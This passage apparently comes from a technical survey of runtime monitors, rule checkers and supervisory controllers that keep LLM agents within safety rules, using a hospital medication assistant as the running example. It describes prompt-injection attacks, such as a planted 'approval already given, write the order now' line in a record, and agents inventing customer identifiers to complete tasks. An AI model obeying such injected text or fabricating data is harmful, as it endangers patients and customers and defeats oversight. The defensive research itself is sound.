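Mallick and colleagues tested *Kaer* on 14 tasks that need a change of plan and 14 attacks on the replanning process. With GPT-5.6 Sol, *Kaer* blocked 92% of attack attempts. ControlValve, which fixes the permitted order of agents in advance, blocked 70%, and a system without defences blocked 35%. Without an attacker, *Kaer* completed 64% of tasks and ControlValve 54%. Most successful attacks on *Kaer* worked through agents' outputs, which its basic version does not check.

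*Kaer*'s rules cover tools and data but not the sequence of steps, so they would not protect the kidney patient. One of its permitted repairs is to rerun a failed step. If the order writer failed after entering an order, rerunning it would create a second order under a single approval. The hospital would have to add its automaton to the check.

The checker also has to be able to reject a revised plan. Miculicich and colleagues found that 11.9% of attacks still succeeded when they told an agent which rule it had broken and asked for a new plan, but blocked nothing.

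The more often the orchestrator replans, the less of each plan it carries out. If it replans after every result, only the first step of each plan runs, and the checker could evaluate only that step from the automaton's current state, as a monitor does.

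## Can a monitor stop unsafe steps as they are proposed?

A monitor can stop an unsafe step if every call has to pass through it before the harness executes the call. The monitor follows only the path that the orchestrator is taking, so it makes one check per step. A ten-step run of the medication assistant needs ten checks, even though 60 million ten-step paths are possible.

A monitor also avoids the growth in states that makes model checking difficult. To track approvals for 20 medicines that are approved separately, it stores 20 yes-or-no values instead of searching about a million combinations. To enforce a limit of 100 orders a day, it stores one number.

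A monitor also does not need a description of the LLM. In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, Ferrando (2025) argues that formally verifying LLMs before deployment is impractical because their reasoning is opaque and developers keep updating them. A monitor checks only what the LLM tries to do, so the hospital can keep the same monitor when it changes the model.

### One run through the monitor

Suppose the orchestrator makes the same mistake with the kidney patient, but a monitor now checks each call against the property automaton.

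| Proposed call | State before | What happens | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist approval | No valid approval | Runs; pharmacist accepts 10 mg | Current dose approved |
| Record lookup | Current dose approved | Runs; finds poor kidney function | Current dose approved |
| Dose calculator | Current dose approved | Runs; new dose is 5 mg | No valid approval |
| Order writer | No valid approval | **Blocked** | No valid approval |
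| Pharmacist approval | No valid approval | Runs; pharmacist accepts 5 mg | Current dose approved |
| Order writer | Current dose approved | Runs; order written | No valid approval |

Before each call, the monitor looks up whether the call would lead to the violation state. After the call, it updates the state with the outcome, because a request for approval counts only if the pharmacist accepts. A blocked call never runs, so it doesn't change the state.

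The monitor only returned a message that the current dose had no approval. The orchestrator responded sensibly by choosing to request approval a second time. If it had instead kept proposing the order, the monitor would have kept blocking it. The hospital's rule would still have held, but the patient would have received no medicine.

### What a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) showed that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if all it can do is watch a system's steps and halt the system. Basin and colleagues (2012) summarize the result as two conditions. The sequence of actions alone must determine whether a run complies, and nothing bad may happen at any point in a compliant run.

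A rule that the assistant must treat two patients alike if they differ only in ethnicity fails the condition about the sequence of actions, because detecting a violation requires comparing two runs.

One rule that fails the other condition requires the assistant to order both a drug and its antidote, or neither. After the assistant orders the drug, the rule does not hold yet, but ordering the antidote would satisfy it. If the monitor stops the run at the drug order, it also prevents the compliant run in which the assistant goes on to order the antidote. If the monitor allows the drug order, the run might end before the assistant orders the antidote, which would break the rule.

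A monitor can enforce this rule if it can also suppress individual actions and insert new ones. *Edit Automata* analyses monitors of this kind. One could hold back the drug order until the orchestrator proposes the antidote, then release both. It could also add a missing step, such as a message to the ward at the end of the run.

Delaying an action is awkward with an LLM orchestrator, which reads each result before it chooses the next step. If the monitor reports that a delayed medication order has gone through, the orchestrator may act on false information. If it reports that the order is waiting, the orchestrator has to identify what would release it. Inserting actions also has limits, since a monitor can request a pharmacist's approval but not give it.

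A monitor also can't enforce some safety properties because they depend on events it can't control. For example, if a pharmacist must review the dose within 30 minutes, the monitor can't keep the deadline from passing. Such rules may need a supervisor, which looks ahead for situations where a violation would become unavoidable.

### Triggers, conditions and responses

Some monitors intervene when a violation becomes likely, using probabilities learned from earlier runs. AgentSpec, the rule language that Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) present in *AGENTSPEC*, checks fixed rules instead. Each rule has three parts:

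- The trigger is an event, such as a proposed bank transfer.
- The check is a list of conditions that must all hold, such as "the recipient is not a verified family member".
- The enforcement is the response. The program can stop the run, ask the user to confirm, carry out a preset action or ask the LLM to reconsider.

AgentSpec hooks into the agent's loop before an action runs, after its result arrives and when the agent finishes. For the hospital, the trigger would be a proposed order, the condition that the current dose has no valid approval, and the response to stop. The language has no temporal operators such as "since", so a programmer would have to write an ordinary function to work out the approval status from the history, and the rule's reliability would depend on that function.

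The researchers tested AgentSpec on a coding agent with 750 risky requests, 30 for each of 25 kinds of risk. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them. In 58 of the unflagged cases, the agent's code did not contain the flaw the request asked for. The rules flagged 91% of the remaining cases. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged about one in six harmless.

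In simulated household tasks, a robot without AgentSpec carried out up to 79% of the hazardous instructions, depending on the hazard. With AgentSpec it carried out none, while its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. In eight driving scenarios, AgentSpec's rules prevented every traffic violation. Evaluating their conditions took less than 3 milliseconds on average, compared with 10 to 25 seconds for a whole run of the robot or coding agent.

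Someone has to think of each danger before a rule can be written against it. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks that the tests contained. They also had o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, write rules from a tenth of the examples, and these caught 87% of the risky code in the remaining cases. Some of o1's rules were too narrow and protected only the configuration files named in the examples. Others were too broad, such as one that banned all pouring to prevent dangerous spills and so kept the robot from watering a plant.

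### Checking a call while the model writes it

Agent-C's rules directly state which calls must come before or after others. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an online shop, where the agent may open an order only if it has already successfully looked up the customer and that customer owns the order. The trace may not show who owns the order, so Agent-C gets this fact from the shop's database through a read-only function.

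A plain "before" rule would be too weak for the hospital, just like "no order until approval". The hospital would have to add a function that reports whether the current dose has an unused approval.

Agent-C intervenes between the model's text and the harness:

1. The LLM generates the name of a tool and then its arguments. Agent-C checks that each argument has the right type, such as a number or a piece of text.
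2. Once the call is complete, Agent-C reads the database values that the rules mention.
3. It translates the rules, the trace so far and the proposed call into first-order logic, which can express statements about all or some of the events in a trace.
4. A solver, a program that searches for values that make a set of formulas true, looks for a way to continue the trace without breaking the rules.
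5. If a compliant continuation exists, the harness runs the call. Otherwise, Agent-C discards the call and the LLM generates another.

Agent-C can access the token probabilities of an open-weight model, so it rewinds the text to the start of the rejected call and makes the same call less likely. With a commercial model, it has to resend the whole prompt. After a fixed number of failed attempts, it records an error and runs nothing.

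Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace complies with the rules, it still complies after any call that Agent-C returns. The proof holds however the LLM chooses its calls, but it assumes that no other process changes the data Agent-C reads. This assumption could fail in a hospital, for example, if a doctor changed the dose in another program just after the check.

Rewinding wastes fewer tokens than prompting again. In the shop tests with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, Agent-C discarded about 18 tokens per call to the agent when it could rewind, and 257 when it had to send a new prompt. The agent also completed more tasks with rewinding, 42% compared with 37%, and followed the rules in every run under both methods.

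### Contracts with counters and amounts

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, which does not need a solver at each step. Each rule is a contract with two parts. The assumption describes what the environment must provide, such as valid information from a policy service, and the guarantee describes what the agent must then do. If something goes wrong, ContrAgent's report shows whether the agent or its environment failed.

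Both parts use temporal logic for finite traces. Their conditions can refer to data, such as a refund's amount, the number of calls to a tool or the tokens used so far. In the paper's example, a refund needs prior approval and may not exceed $42, so ContrAgent blocks a $50 refund even if approval came first.

ContrAgent keeps the counters outside the automaton. At each event, it updates the counters, evaluates each comparison as true or false, and uses the results to find the next state. It can therefore check the limit of 100 orders a day without an automaton with 101 states, and the time per event does not depend on the length of the run.

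When a call breaks a contract, ContrAgent can block it, redirect it to a safe alternative or pass the decision to a human. The model receives the name of the contract, a short explanation and, where possible, the call it should make first.

A contract can also require a later action. If a confirmation must be the next action after a refund, ContrAgent can block everything else. If the confirmation only has to come eventually, Schneider's limit applies again, because no single action breaks the contract. ContrAgent then reminds the agent at the end of the session and records a failure if the confirmation never comes.

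Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent with Gemini 2.5 Flash on simulated customer service in seven areas, including banking and healthcare. The written procedures allowed some tasks and forbade others.

| Method | Allowed tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedures | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedures in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second LLM judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
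| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

The prompt and the LLM judge also blocked many allowed tasks. With ten or more constraints, the agent that had the procedures in its prompt completed only 18% of allowed tasks, while the completion rate with ContrAgent stayed at 77% or above. On a weaker version of Gemini, the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%.

In healthcare, ContrAgent blocked every forbidden task, but completion of allowed tasks fell from 90% to 83%. The agent received the message about the blocked call and could have tried again, but it didn't.

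In a separate test, the researchers replayed recorded attacks in which documents or emails contained malicious instructions. ContrAgent would have reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%, while adding 0.16 milliseconds per call. However, its list of legitimate recipients came partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a real deployment would not have. Of the attacks it missed, 82% involved no malicious call. Some, for example, only changed the agent's reply. Likewise, a monitor on the medication assistant's calls would not detect bad advice in an ordinary message to a nurse.

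### Physical devices

*SafeOrchestrate* (Ashfaq, Sadik and colleagues, 2026) applies similar checks to household, greenhouse and factory devices, with the rule taken from the user's request. For example, if the user writes that the conveyor belt should move when the robot arm is holding an item, an LLM turns this into a formula in the style of temporal logic and matches its parts to the devices' functions.

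The program then reads the relevant sensors once. If the arm is empty, the belt stays still. If the arm is holding something, a solver checks whether starting the belt is consistent with the rest of the formula and with any separate safety constraints, such as an emergency stop.

Before these checks, the program removes the temporal operators, so the formula describes only the current moment, and the hospital's rule would lose its "since". The sensor readings can also go out of date, because the program doesn't reread them between actions for the same goal.

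The researchers compared SafeOrchestrate with an LLM that called the devices directly, using GPT-4.1 on eight simulated tasks. SafeOrchestrate carried out all the required actions in every task. The direct LLM did equally well on the simplest tasks but scored 17% on one that required it to lower a speaker's volume when the doorbell rang, notify the user and restore the volume. The researchers had limited the direct LLM to three rounds of tool calls, which may have lowered its scores most on tasks like this one.

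These results provide little evidence about safety, because the set of separate safety constraints was empty in every test and no test contained a conflict between rules. The solver does not check rules with several actions. Only a worked example shows the program keeping the belt still when there is an obstacle. Ashfaq and colleagues acknowledge these gaps, and did not measure how much time the checks add.

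### Do blocked steps lead to completed tasks?

After a monitor blocks an unsafe step, the orchestrator can complete the task only if it finds a safe way forward. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this on τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for an airline and an online shop, each with a written policy. The tests used two fairly small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B.

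In the strictest of three designs, the same LLM plans, proposes a call and then, with the policy in its prompt, acts as a verifier that accepts or rejects the call. After a rejection, it reads the criticism and tries again. If it rejects three proposals in a row, the third one runs anyway.

In the study, GPT-OSS-20B as verifier intercepted 94% of non-compliant calls on the shop tasks, yet the safe success rate was below 5% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, design and type of task. The designs with a verifier also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, an overhead the researchers call the "verifier tax".

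The verifier let through nearly all the unsafe successes. Without a verifier, GPT-OSS-20B completed 21.2% of the shop tasks, none of them safely. With the strictest verifier, it completed 21.5% of the tasks, and 0.6% safely. The verifier did not turn safe successes into failures, because there were almost no safe successes to begin with.

The rule that lets the third proposal run can explain at most one of the unsafe successes, because it applied in 28 of 1,980 runs with a verifier and only one of those runs completed its task. In the other unsafe successes, the verifier must have accepted the calls that broke the policy. The 94% figure therefore probably leaves out many of the violations the researchers found in their later audit.

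Most violations on the shop tasks involved invented identifiers. In one run without a verifier, a customer did not want to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The simulated shop accepted this, and the agent completed the task. An LLM can easily overlook an invented identifier, but code can check whether each identifier appeared earlier in the conversation or in a tool's result. Sah and colleagues proposed such a check but did not test it.

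Dantas and colleagues attribute the low safe success rate to agents finding other unsafe routes after a block. The study's figures only weakly support this explanation. Among runs without a tool error, 18.7% succeeded when the verifier rejected a call, compared with 21.3% when it did not. Among runs with a tool error, the rates were 7.7% and 13.1%. These figures include unsafe successes, but they suggest the models struggled with the tasks whether or not the verifier intervened. Dantas and colleagues also give the finding their lowest certainty rating because it rests on a single study.

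### Why Agent-C did better on the same benchmark

Kamath and colleagues also used τ-bench but report the opposite pattern. With Agent-C, every run complied with the rules, and the safe success rate rose for every model.

| Check | Model | Shop, without check | Shop, with check | Airline, without check | Airline, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM verifier | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
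| LLM verifier | GLM-4-9B | 2.6% | 2.9% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| Agent-C | Qwen3-8B | 11.3% | 42.1% | 12.0% | 39.3% |
| Agent-C | Qwen3-32B | 25.5% | 53.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| Agent-C | GPT-5 | 71.0% | 73.6% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Agent-C | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.5% | 42.0% | 43.5% |

The size of the model cannot explain the whole difference, since Qwen3-8B is smaller than both models in the other study. The designs differ in several ways that probably matter more:

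- **What performs the check.** Agent-C's solver compares a call with the trace and the shop's database. If the rules require the customer to own the order, an invented customer fails the check. The LLM verifier has only text to go on.
- **What happens after repeated rejections.** Agent-C never runs a rejected call, whereas the LLM verifier's design runs the third one.
- **How the model finds an alternative.** With open-weight models, Agent-C removes the rejected call from the text and makes it less likely to recur. In the other design, the model has to work out a better call from the criticism. When it failed three times in a row, the verifier had given the same reason each time.

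The two sets of scores also measure somewhat different things. Sah and colleagues counted any identifier without a source as a violation, while Kamath and colleagues measured compliance with the policies they had written as formal rules. The simulated customers differed too, and a confused customer can make a task fail no matter how good the agent is. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customers in the Agent-C tests, and a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, played them in the other study.

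A safe success rate can change completely depending on what counts as a violation. Xiao and colleagues used ContrAgent to score recorded runs from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Claude 3.7 completed 25–60% of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the type of task, but it broke a rule in at least one attempt at each of these tasks. In 97–99% of its successful runs, it wrote to the user and called a tool in the same turn, which the policies forbid. This is much less serious than showing a user a stranger's order, but both count equally against a safe success rate.

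Agent-C helped most with models that often broke the rules. Without a check, Qwen3-8B complied in only 23% of shop runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 already complied in 93%. When customers were malicious, however, Claude carried out the harmful request in 29% of shop runs without a check and in none with Agent-C.

On the airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec had a slightly higher safe success rate than Agent-C (38.7% compared with 35.8%), although 21% of AgentSpec's runs broke a rule. Agent-C was also slower. With Qwen3-32B, an average task took 480 seconds with Agent-C, 409 with AgentSpec and 333 with no check.

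With Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied fully but failed to complete 56% of the airline tasks. An airline customer can usually call back later, but a patient may need the medicine within the hour. The hospital's monitor would therefore have to alert a human whenever the assistant stopped without a valid order.

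## Can safety be guaranteed whatever the model proposes and whatever the tools return?

A harness can guarantee that a safety rule holds whatever the model proposes and whatever the tools return, but it may have to refuse steps that break no rule themselves. A monitor that blocks only the step that breaks the rule can fail, because the harness may be unable to refuse that step.

Suppose the order writer now programs an automatic pump, which starts giving the drug five minutes later without any further call. The hospital adds a second rule that the pump must not start while a test result shows that the drug would be dangerous. A pharmacist approves a potassium infusion, the latest results are normal, and the monitor allows the order. Two minutes later, the laboratory reports that the patient's potassium is already too high, but the pump still starts three minutes after that.

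The test result and the start of the pump are both uncontrollable events, meaning the harness cannot block them. The last step it could have blocked was the order, which looked safe at the time.

Basin and colleagues work out which rules a monitor can enforce when it can observe some events but not prevent them. It can enforce a ban on logging in for some time after a failure, because it can refuse the login even though it could not prevent the failure. It cannot enforce the pump rule or the 30-minute deadline for a pharmacist's review. Their definition also requires that a monitor never stop a run that would have complied. Refusing the potassium order would break this requirement, since usually no dangerous result arrives in those five minutes. Guaranteeing the pump rule therefore means stopping some runs that would have complied.

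### Removing states until nothing changes

Supervisory control rules out as few of those runs as possible. In *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987), Ramadge and Wonham reduced the problem to finding the largest set of acceptable event sequences that no uncontrollable event can leave. Their survey *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989) gives machine breakdowns and lost network packets as examples of uncontrollable events.

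For a system with finitely many states, the computation runs as follows:

1. Remove every forbidden state.
2. Remove every state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a removed state.
3. Remove every state from which the run can no longer finish without passing through a removed state.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until neither removes anything.

If the starting state remains at the end, the supervisor allows exactly those controllable steps that lead to a remaining state. If it has been removed, no supervisor can both enforce the rule and always leave a way to finish.

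For the pump, assume that the pharmacist has already approved the dose. The removals then spread backwards from the violation:

| Round | Removed state | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drug given despite a dangerous result | Forbidden |
| 2 | Order under way, dangerous result | The pump can start by itself |
| 3 | Order under way, no dangerous result | A dangerous result can arrive |
| 4 | No order yet, with or without a dangerous result | The assistant can't finish without an order |

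The fourth round removes the starting state. If the hospital lets the assistant hand a case to a doctor, the handoff counts as a way to finish, so the states without an order remain. But the supervisor still refuses every order, so every patient goes to the doctor.

The hospital can solve the problem by splitting the order into two calls. The first makes the pump prepare the dose, and the second releases it to the patient immediately. The system can then enter the forbidden state only through a release after a dangerous result, and the harness can refuse that release. The supervisor can therefore allow the preparation, even though a dangerous result may arrive during it.

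The assistant also needs a way to discard a prepared dose and hand the case over. Otherwise, if the result stayed dangerous, the assistant could never finish, and the removals would spread back to the start as before. The release must take effect at once, because a delay of even a minute would leave time for another dangerous result.

A supervisor computed this way enforces every modelled rule, blocks only controllable events and always leaves a way to finish (*Supervisory control synthesis for multilevel DES with local buses*, 2025). It is also the most permissive supervisor with these properties. The union of any two sets of states that satisfy the conditions also satisfies them, so there must be one largest set.

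Ramadge and Wonham illustrate the method with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. The supervisor can close every door except one of the cat's. The animals must never meet, and both must always be able to return to their starting rooms. The animals' positions have 25 combinations, but a supervisor with two states is enough. It shuts the mouse in when the cat leaves its room, and when the mouse leaves, it shuts the cat in and limits the mouse to three rooms from which it can return.

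### Approvals as marks that an order spends

*Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) applies supervisory control to LLM agents. It describes the system as a Petri net, a diagram made of transitions and places that hold marks. When a transition fires, it takes marks from some places and adds marks to others. It can fire only if the places it takes from hold enough marks. The state of the system is the number of marks in each place.

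In such a net, each approval by the pharmacist adds one mark to a place called "approved", and each order written removes one. If the place starts with m₀ marks, then after *a* approvals and *e* orders it holds m₀ + *a* − *e*. A place can't hold a negative number of marks, so *e* ≤ m₀ + *a*. If it starts with no marks, there can never be more orders than approvals. This holds for runs of any length, and proving it doesn't require searching the states.

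No finite automaton can express this rule if the number of unused approvals has no limit. An automaton with ten states, for example, must be in the same state after two different numbers of approvals between 0 and 10, say four and seven. It then treats the next seven orders the same way in both cases, so it either permits three unapproved orders in the first or refuses approved ones in the second. The hospital's original rule needs only three states because approvals don't accumulate under it.

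A transition can also test for a mark without consuming it. Testing for the approval mark this way would let one approval cover any number of orders, as the faulty guard in the testing example did. The person who draws the net has to choose correctly between testing for a mark and consuming it.

Marks can also carry data. Gu and Zhu attach a digital fingerprint of the approved software to each approval, so that nobody can use it for a different version. In the hospital, each mark could record the patient and the dose, so the kidney patient's approval for 10 mg would not permit an order for 5 mg. But if the assistant recalculated the dose to 5 mg and then back to 10 mg, the old mark would match again. To enforce the hospital's rule, a recalculation would also have to remove the mark.

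The harness executes a proposed call only if it passes four checks:

1. The interface can match the text to one of this agent's transitions.
2. A validator accepts the content, such as the recipient of a message.
3. The net holds the marks that the transition needs.
4. The supervisor permits the transition in the current state.

Suppose a patient's record contains the sentence "approval already given, write the order now" and the model follows it. The first two checks may pass, but the third fails however the injected sentence is worded, because the "approved" place is empty. The harness also records every tool result, human decision and alarm as an uncontrollable transition. If an event occurs that the net doesn't allow for, the harness stops admitting calls and alerts a human.

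The resulting proof covers every sequence of proposals and outside events in the net, and it holds for the running system under four assumptions about how well the net tracks that system. It concerns which actions occur, in what order and how often. Gu and Zhu leave harmful content in permitted calls to the validator, which they do not analyse.

### A release that no supervisor could make safe

Gu and Zhu tested the method on a model of an agent that releases software. The agent plans a change, runs tests and a security scan, obtains a human approval and starts a rollout. An incident can freeze releases at any time, and no release may go live during a freeze. The net has 20 places and 18 transitions. They computed a supervisor for five versions:

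| Version | Reachable states | States kept | Can the agent deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step rollout, harness can stop its completion | 27 | 22 | No |
| Same, and the agent can abort a rollout | 28 | 25 | No |
| Same, and a freeze can end | 30 | 28 | Yes |
| Same, but harness cannot stop completion | 30 | 24 | No |
| Two-step rollout, harness cannot stop completion | 32 | 30 | Yes |

In the first version, a freeze never ends, so an approval still unused when one begins can never lead to a finished release. The supervisor therefore prevents all approvals. Aborting helps with a rollout already under way but not with an unused approval. Once freezes can end, the agent can deploy.

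The third version looks safe only because it assumes that the supervisor can stop a rollout from completing. In practice, the deployment infrastructure completes the rollout by itself, just as the pump acts by itself. When Gu and Zhu changed this event from controllable to uncontrollable, the computation removed every state with a rollout under way, so no safe supervisor could allow a deployment. Adding a separate publishing step solved the problem.

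The fourth version still lets the supervisor prevent a human approval. When the researchers also made the test verdicts and the human review uncontrollable, only six states remained, and in all of them the run had already finished, so no supervisor could be both safe and able to finish. The two-step version works whether or not these events are controllable.

Gu and Zhu also tested the harness with a script in place of the LLM. The script proposed the correct steps but sometimes too early, and an injected instruction made it propose an immediate deployment with a probability of up to 50%. In 10,000 runs at each setting, the harness allowed no unapproved deployment and completed every task. It also blocked about 1.5 harmless but early proposals per run.

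A simulated classifier that looked only for injected requests did worse. Even without an attack, about 15% of its runs ended in an unapproved deployment, because the script sometimes proposed one too early and the classifier had no malicious text to detect. The test is weaker evidence about whether real agents would finish their tasks, since the script always continued after a refusal and an LLM might give up. It also covered only the check for marks, not the supervisor.

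### The cost of looking ahead

Computing the most permissive supervisor takes time at most proportional to *Q*²*T*, where *Q* is the number of reachable states and *T* is the number of transitions. For the two-step release agent, *Q*²*T* is about 18,000, so the computation is trivial. During a run, the harness only looks up which steps the supervisor allows in the current state.

The difficulty, as in model checking, is the number of states. The two-step medication order has nine states, six for its three stages with or without a dangerous result and three for its possible endings. Twenty such orders at once would have 9²⁰ combinations of states, or about 10¹⁹.

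Using a separate supervisor for each rule reduces the work. Ramadge and Wonham show that running the supervisors together preserves safety, but the system may get stuck even if it could finish under each supervisor alone. For example, one supervisor might block the call to the pharmacist until the interaction check has run, while another blocks the interaction check until the pharmacist has approved.

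Hidden events are harder to deal with. *On the Control of Discrete-Event Dynamical Systems* (Tsitsiklis, 1987) shows that a supervisor that observes every event is easy to compute, relative to the number of states, but that the problem is intractable in general when some events are hidden. If the pump didn't report when it had finished preparing a dose, the supervisor would have to allow for every state the pump might be in.

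No program can decide in general whether rules ever forbid anything if they use two counters that can rise, fall and be tested for zero (Ray, 2026, *What Can Be Enforced?*). The question can be decided for a restricted class of rules in which counters only rise and are compared with fixed limits, such as a daily spending cap. Gu and Zhu avoid the problem by requiring the supervisor to have a finite number of reachable states, although the inequality for approvals doesn't need this limit.

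### When the most permissive supervisor causes more retries

In a factory, an event that the supervisor disables doesn't happen. An LLM that proposes a disabled step receives an error and may try again, and every attempt requires another call to the model. Gu and Zhu show that the supervisor that permits the most steps can require many more calls than a stricter one.

In a hospital version of their example, the assistant can finish a case directly or first open a letter that contains an injected instruction to write a forbidden order. The model proposes opening the letter with probability *a* and finishing directly with probability 1 − *a*. After reading the letter, it proposes writing the forbidden order with probability *b* and finishing the case with probability 1 − *b*.

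The most permissive supervisor lets the model open the letter, since reading it breaks no rule, and then blocks the forbidden order each time the model proposes it. This takes an average of 1 + *a*/(1 − *b*) model calls. A stricter supervisor blocks opening the letter, which takes an average of 1/(1 − *a*) calls. If *a* is 0.5, the stricter supervisor averages two calls, while the permissive one averages six if *b* is 0.9 and 51 if *b* is 0.99. The permissive supervisor's average grows without limit as *b* approaches 1.

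If the number of calls is limited, these retries can use up the limit before the task is finished. With *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.99 and at most 20 calls, the assistant fails to finish 41% of cases under the permissive supervisor and about one in a million under the stricter one.

Gu and Zhu's program finds the best supervisor by starting from the most permissive safe one and removing permission for a step if allowing it has a higher expected cost than refusing it and waiting for another proposal. Because the program only removes permissions, a bad estimate of the model's behaviour can't make the result unsafe, but it can make it inefficient. For example, if the true values are *a* = 0.99 and *b* = 0.01 but the program uses 0.5 and 0.99, it picks the stricter supervisor, which needs 100 calls instead of two.

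The release agent gives a less obvious case. Its tests and security scan can run in either order, but suppose that after the tests the model tends to ask for a premature deployment, with probability *h*, instead of proposing the scan. When the model proposes the tests first, the supervisor has two options:

- **Allow the tests.** The model then proposes the scan with probability 1 − *h*, which takes 1/(1 − *h*) further calls on average.
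- **Refuse the tests until the scan has run.** The model proposes the scan with probability 0.425 and then the tests with probability 0.85. This takes 1/0.425 + 1/0.85 = 60/17, or about 3.5 further calls.

Refusing is cheaper when 1/(1 − *h*) exceeds 60/17, that is, when *h* is above 43/60 (about 72%). At *h* = 0.98, premature requests add 24.4 refusals per run on average under the most permissive supervisor and 1.2 under the cheaper one. If such requests are equally likely after either check, changing the order saves nothing.

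The researchers chose these probabilities for illustration. They also assume that a refused model draws its next proposal from the same distribution, whereas a real model receives the error and may propose something different. Ray tested this on tasks with injected instructions, using a small LLM as the agent and other LLMs to judge its calls. In 389 paired tasks, one judge prevented 34 attacks that succeeded without it, but five other attacks succeeded only when it was present. For a second judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. Some of these differences may be ordinary variation between runs.

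Ray also proves that records of runs without blocking can't, in general, determine how well a system will work with blocking. Two agents can behave identically until the first refusal, after which one stops and the other proposes a new violation. The hospital would therefore have to estimate the effect of retries from runs with the supervisor on.

Telling the model which steps are permitted could reduce retries. *MENTOR* (2026) returns its verdict and advice with the tool's result, or changes the probabilities of tool names and arguments as the model writes a call. It uses an LLM to label calls and results as events, so a wrong label could lead to a wrong decision. Gu and Zhu's harness instead hides the list of permitted steps. Their cost calculation depends on the list being hidden, and an attacker could otherwise learn protected information from what the harness refuses.

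### Correcting a robot's commands

A harness can also replace an unsafe step instead of refusing it. *SafeTap* (Rodríguez and Sánchez, 2026) does this for a simulated four-legged robot that follows commands in ordinary language. An LLM translates each command into settings such as gait, speed and direction. A supervisor called a shield then checks the settings and corrects them if necessary. One rule limits the robot's speed on slippery ground, and another forbids jumping when the battery is low.

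The researchers compute the shield in advance by treating the task as a game between the robot and its surroundings. The surroundings may change in any way the model allows, such as from flat to slippery ground in one step, and the shield must always have a safe response. It takes 17 bits to describe an action and 20 to describe the surroundings, so there are 2³⁷, or about 137 billion, combinations at each step. The program reduces these to the yes-or-no conditions that matter for the rules, such as whether the speed is above the limit.

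The tests covered four versions of the robot and 480,000 steps in each setting. Without the shield, the robot broke a rule 495 times when a person gave the commands and 560 times when an LLM planned them. With the shield, it never broke a rule. The simulation describes the surroundings in the same categories as the shield's model, so this result mainly confirms that the program works as designed. A physical robot would also have sensor errors and make movements that the model leaves out.

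The shield took an average of 0.095 milliseconds per step. The study also reports 3.6 milliseconds for each translation by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is implausibly fast for a large LLM, so the total time per step is not a reliable estimate for a real deployment.

Explaining each correction to the LLM planner reduced repeated unsafe proposals by 59%. This supports Ray's point that a model's behaviour changes after an intervention. The robot still needed the shield because the planner continued to make some unsafe proposals.

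In a separate test with vague or playful commands, the shield also reduced the robot's average speed from 10.95 to 7.08 on a scale from 0 to 15. The shield intervened at a rate of about 7%, although the unshielded robot broke a rule only 123 times in 160,000 steps (0.08%). Rodríguez and Sánchez do not explain this difference. Some interventions may have prevented later violations, but others may have been unnecessary.

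Correction suits the robot because it can usually slow down without much harm. The medication assistant has no similarly safe default. If a shield changed an order from 10 mg to 5 mg, it would write a dose that no pharmacist had approved, so the harness should refuse the order and return the case to the pharmacist.

### When an absolute guarantee refuses too much

A guarantee against every possible event treats rare events like common ones. With the original pump, the supervisor refuses every order because a dangerous result might arrive within five minutes. If such results arrive at random, on average once every 100 days per patient, the chance that one arrives in a given five-minute period is about 1 in 29,000. If the hospital can't replace the pump, it may prefer this risk to sending every patient to a doctor.

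*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) describes a shield that restricts which actions an agent can take. The shield starts by allowing every action and calculates an upper bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state. It then removes actions until the bound is within a chosen risk budget, preferring removals that leave a route to the goal. In a test on a 49-state grid with a budget of 10% over 16 steps, it blocked the way into the hazard and left a route around it. A 10% budget would be far too high for medication orders, and a much smaller one would require much more precise estimates of how often each event occurs.

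## How likely is a violation, and how well can that be estimated?

A hospital that accepts a small risk of violations has to estimate that risk. The simplest evidence is a series of clean runs. If N independent runs of the medication assistant contain no violation, the hospital can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 3/N. After 500 clean runs, the bound is about 0.6%, or one run in 167.

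To derive the bound, let p be the probability that a run breaks the rule. All N runs are then clean with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The bound is the value of p at which a clean record this long would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/N.

A bound of one in a million therefore needs about three million clean runs, which would take the ward 16 years at 500 runs a day. Every violation raises the number:

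| Violations in N runs | 95% upper bound on the rate | Runs needed for a bound of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/N | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7/N | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3/N | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 10.5/N | 10.5 million |

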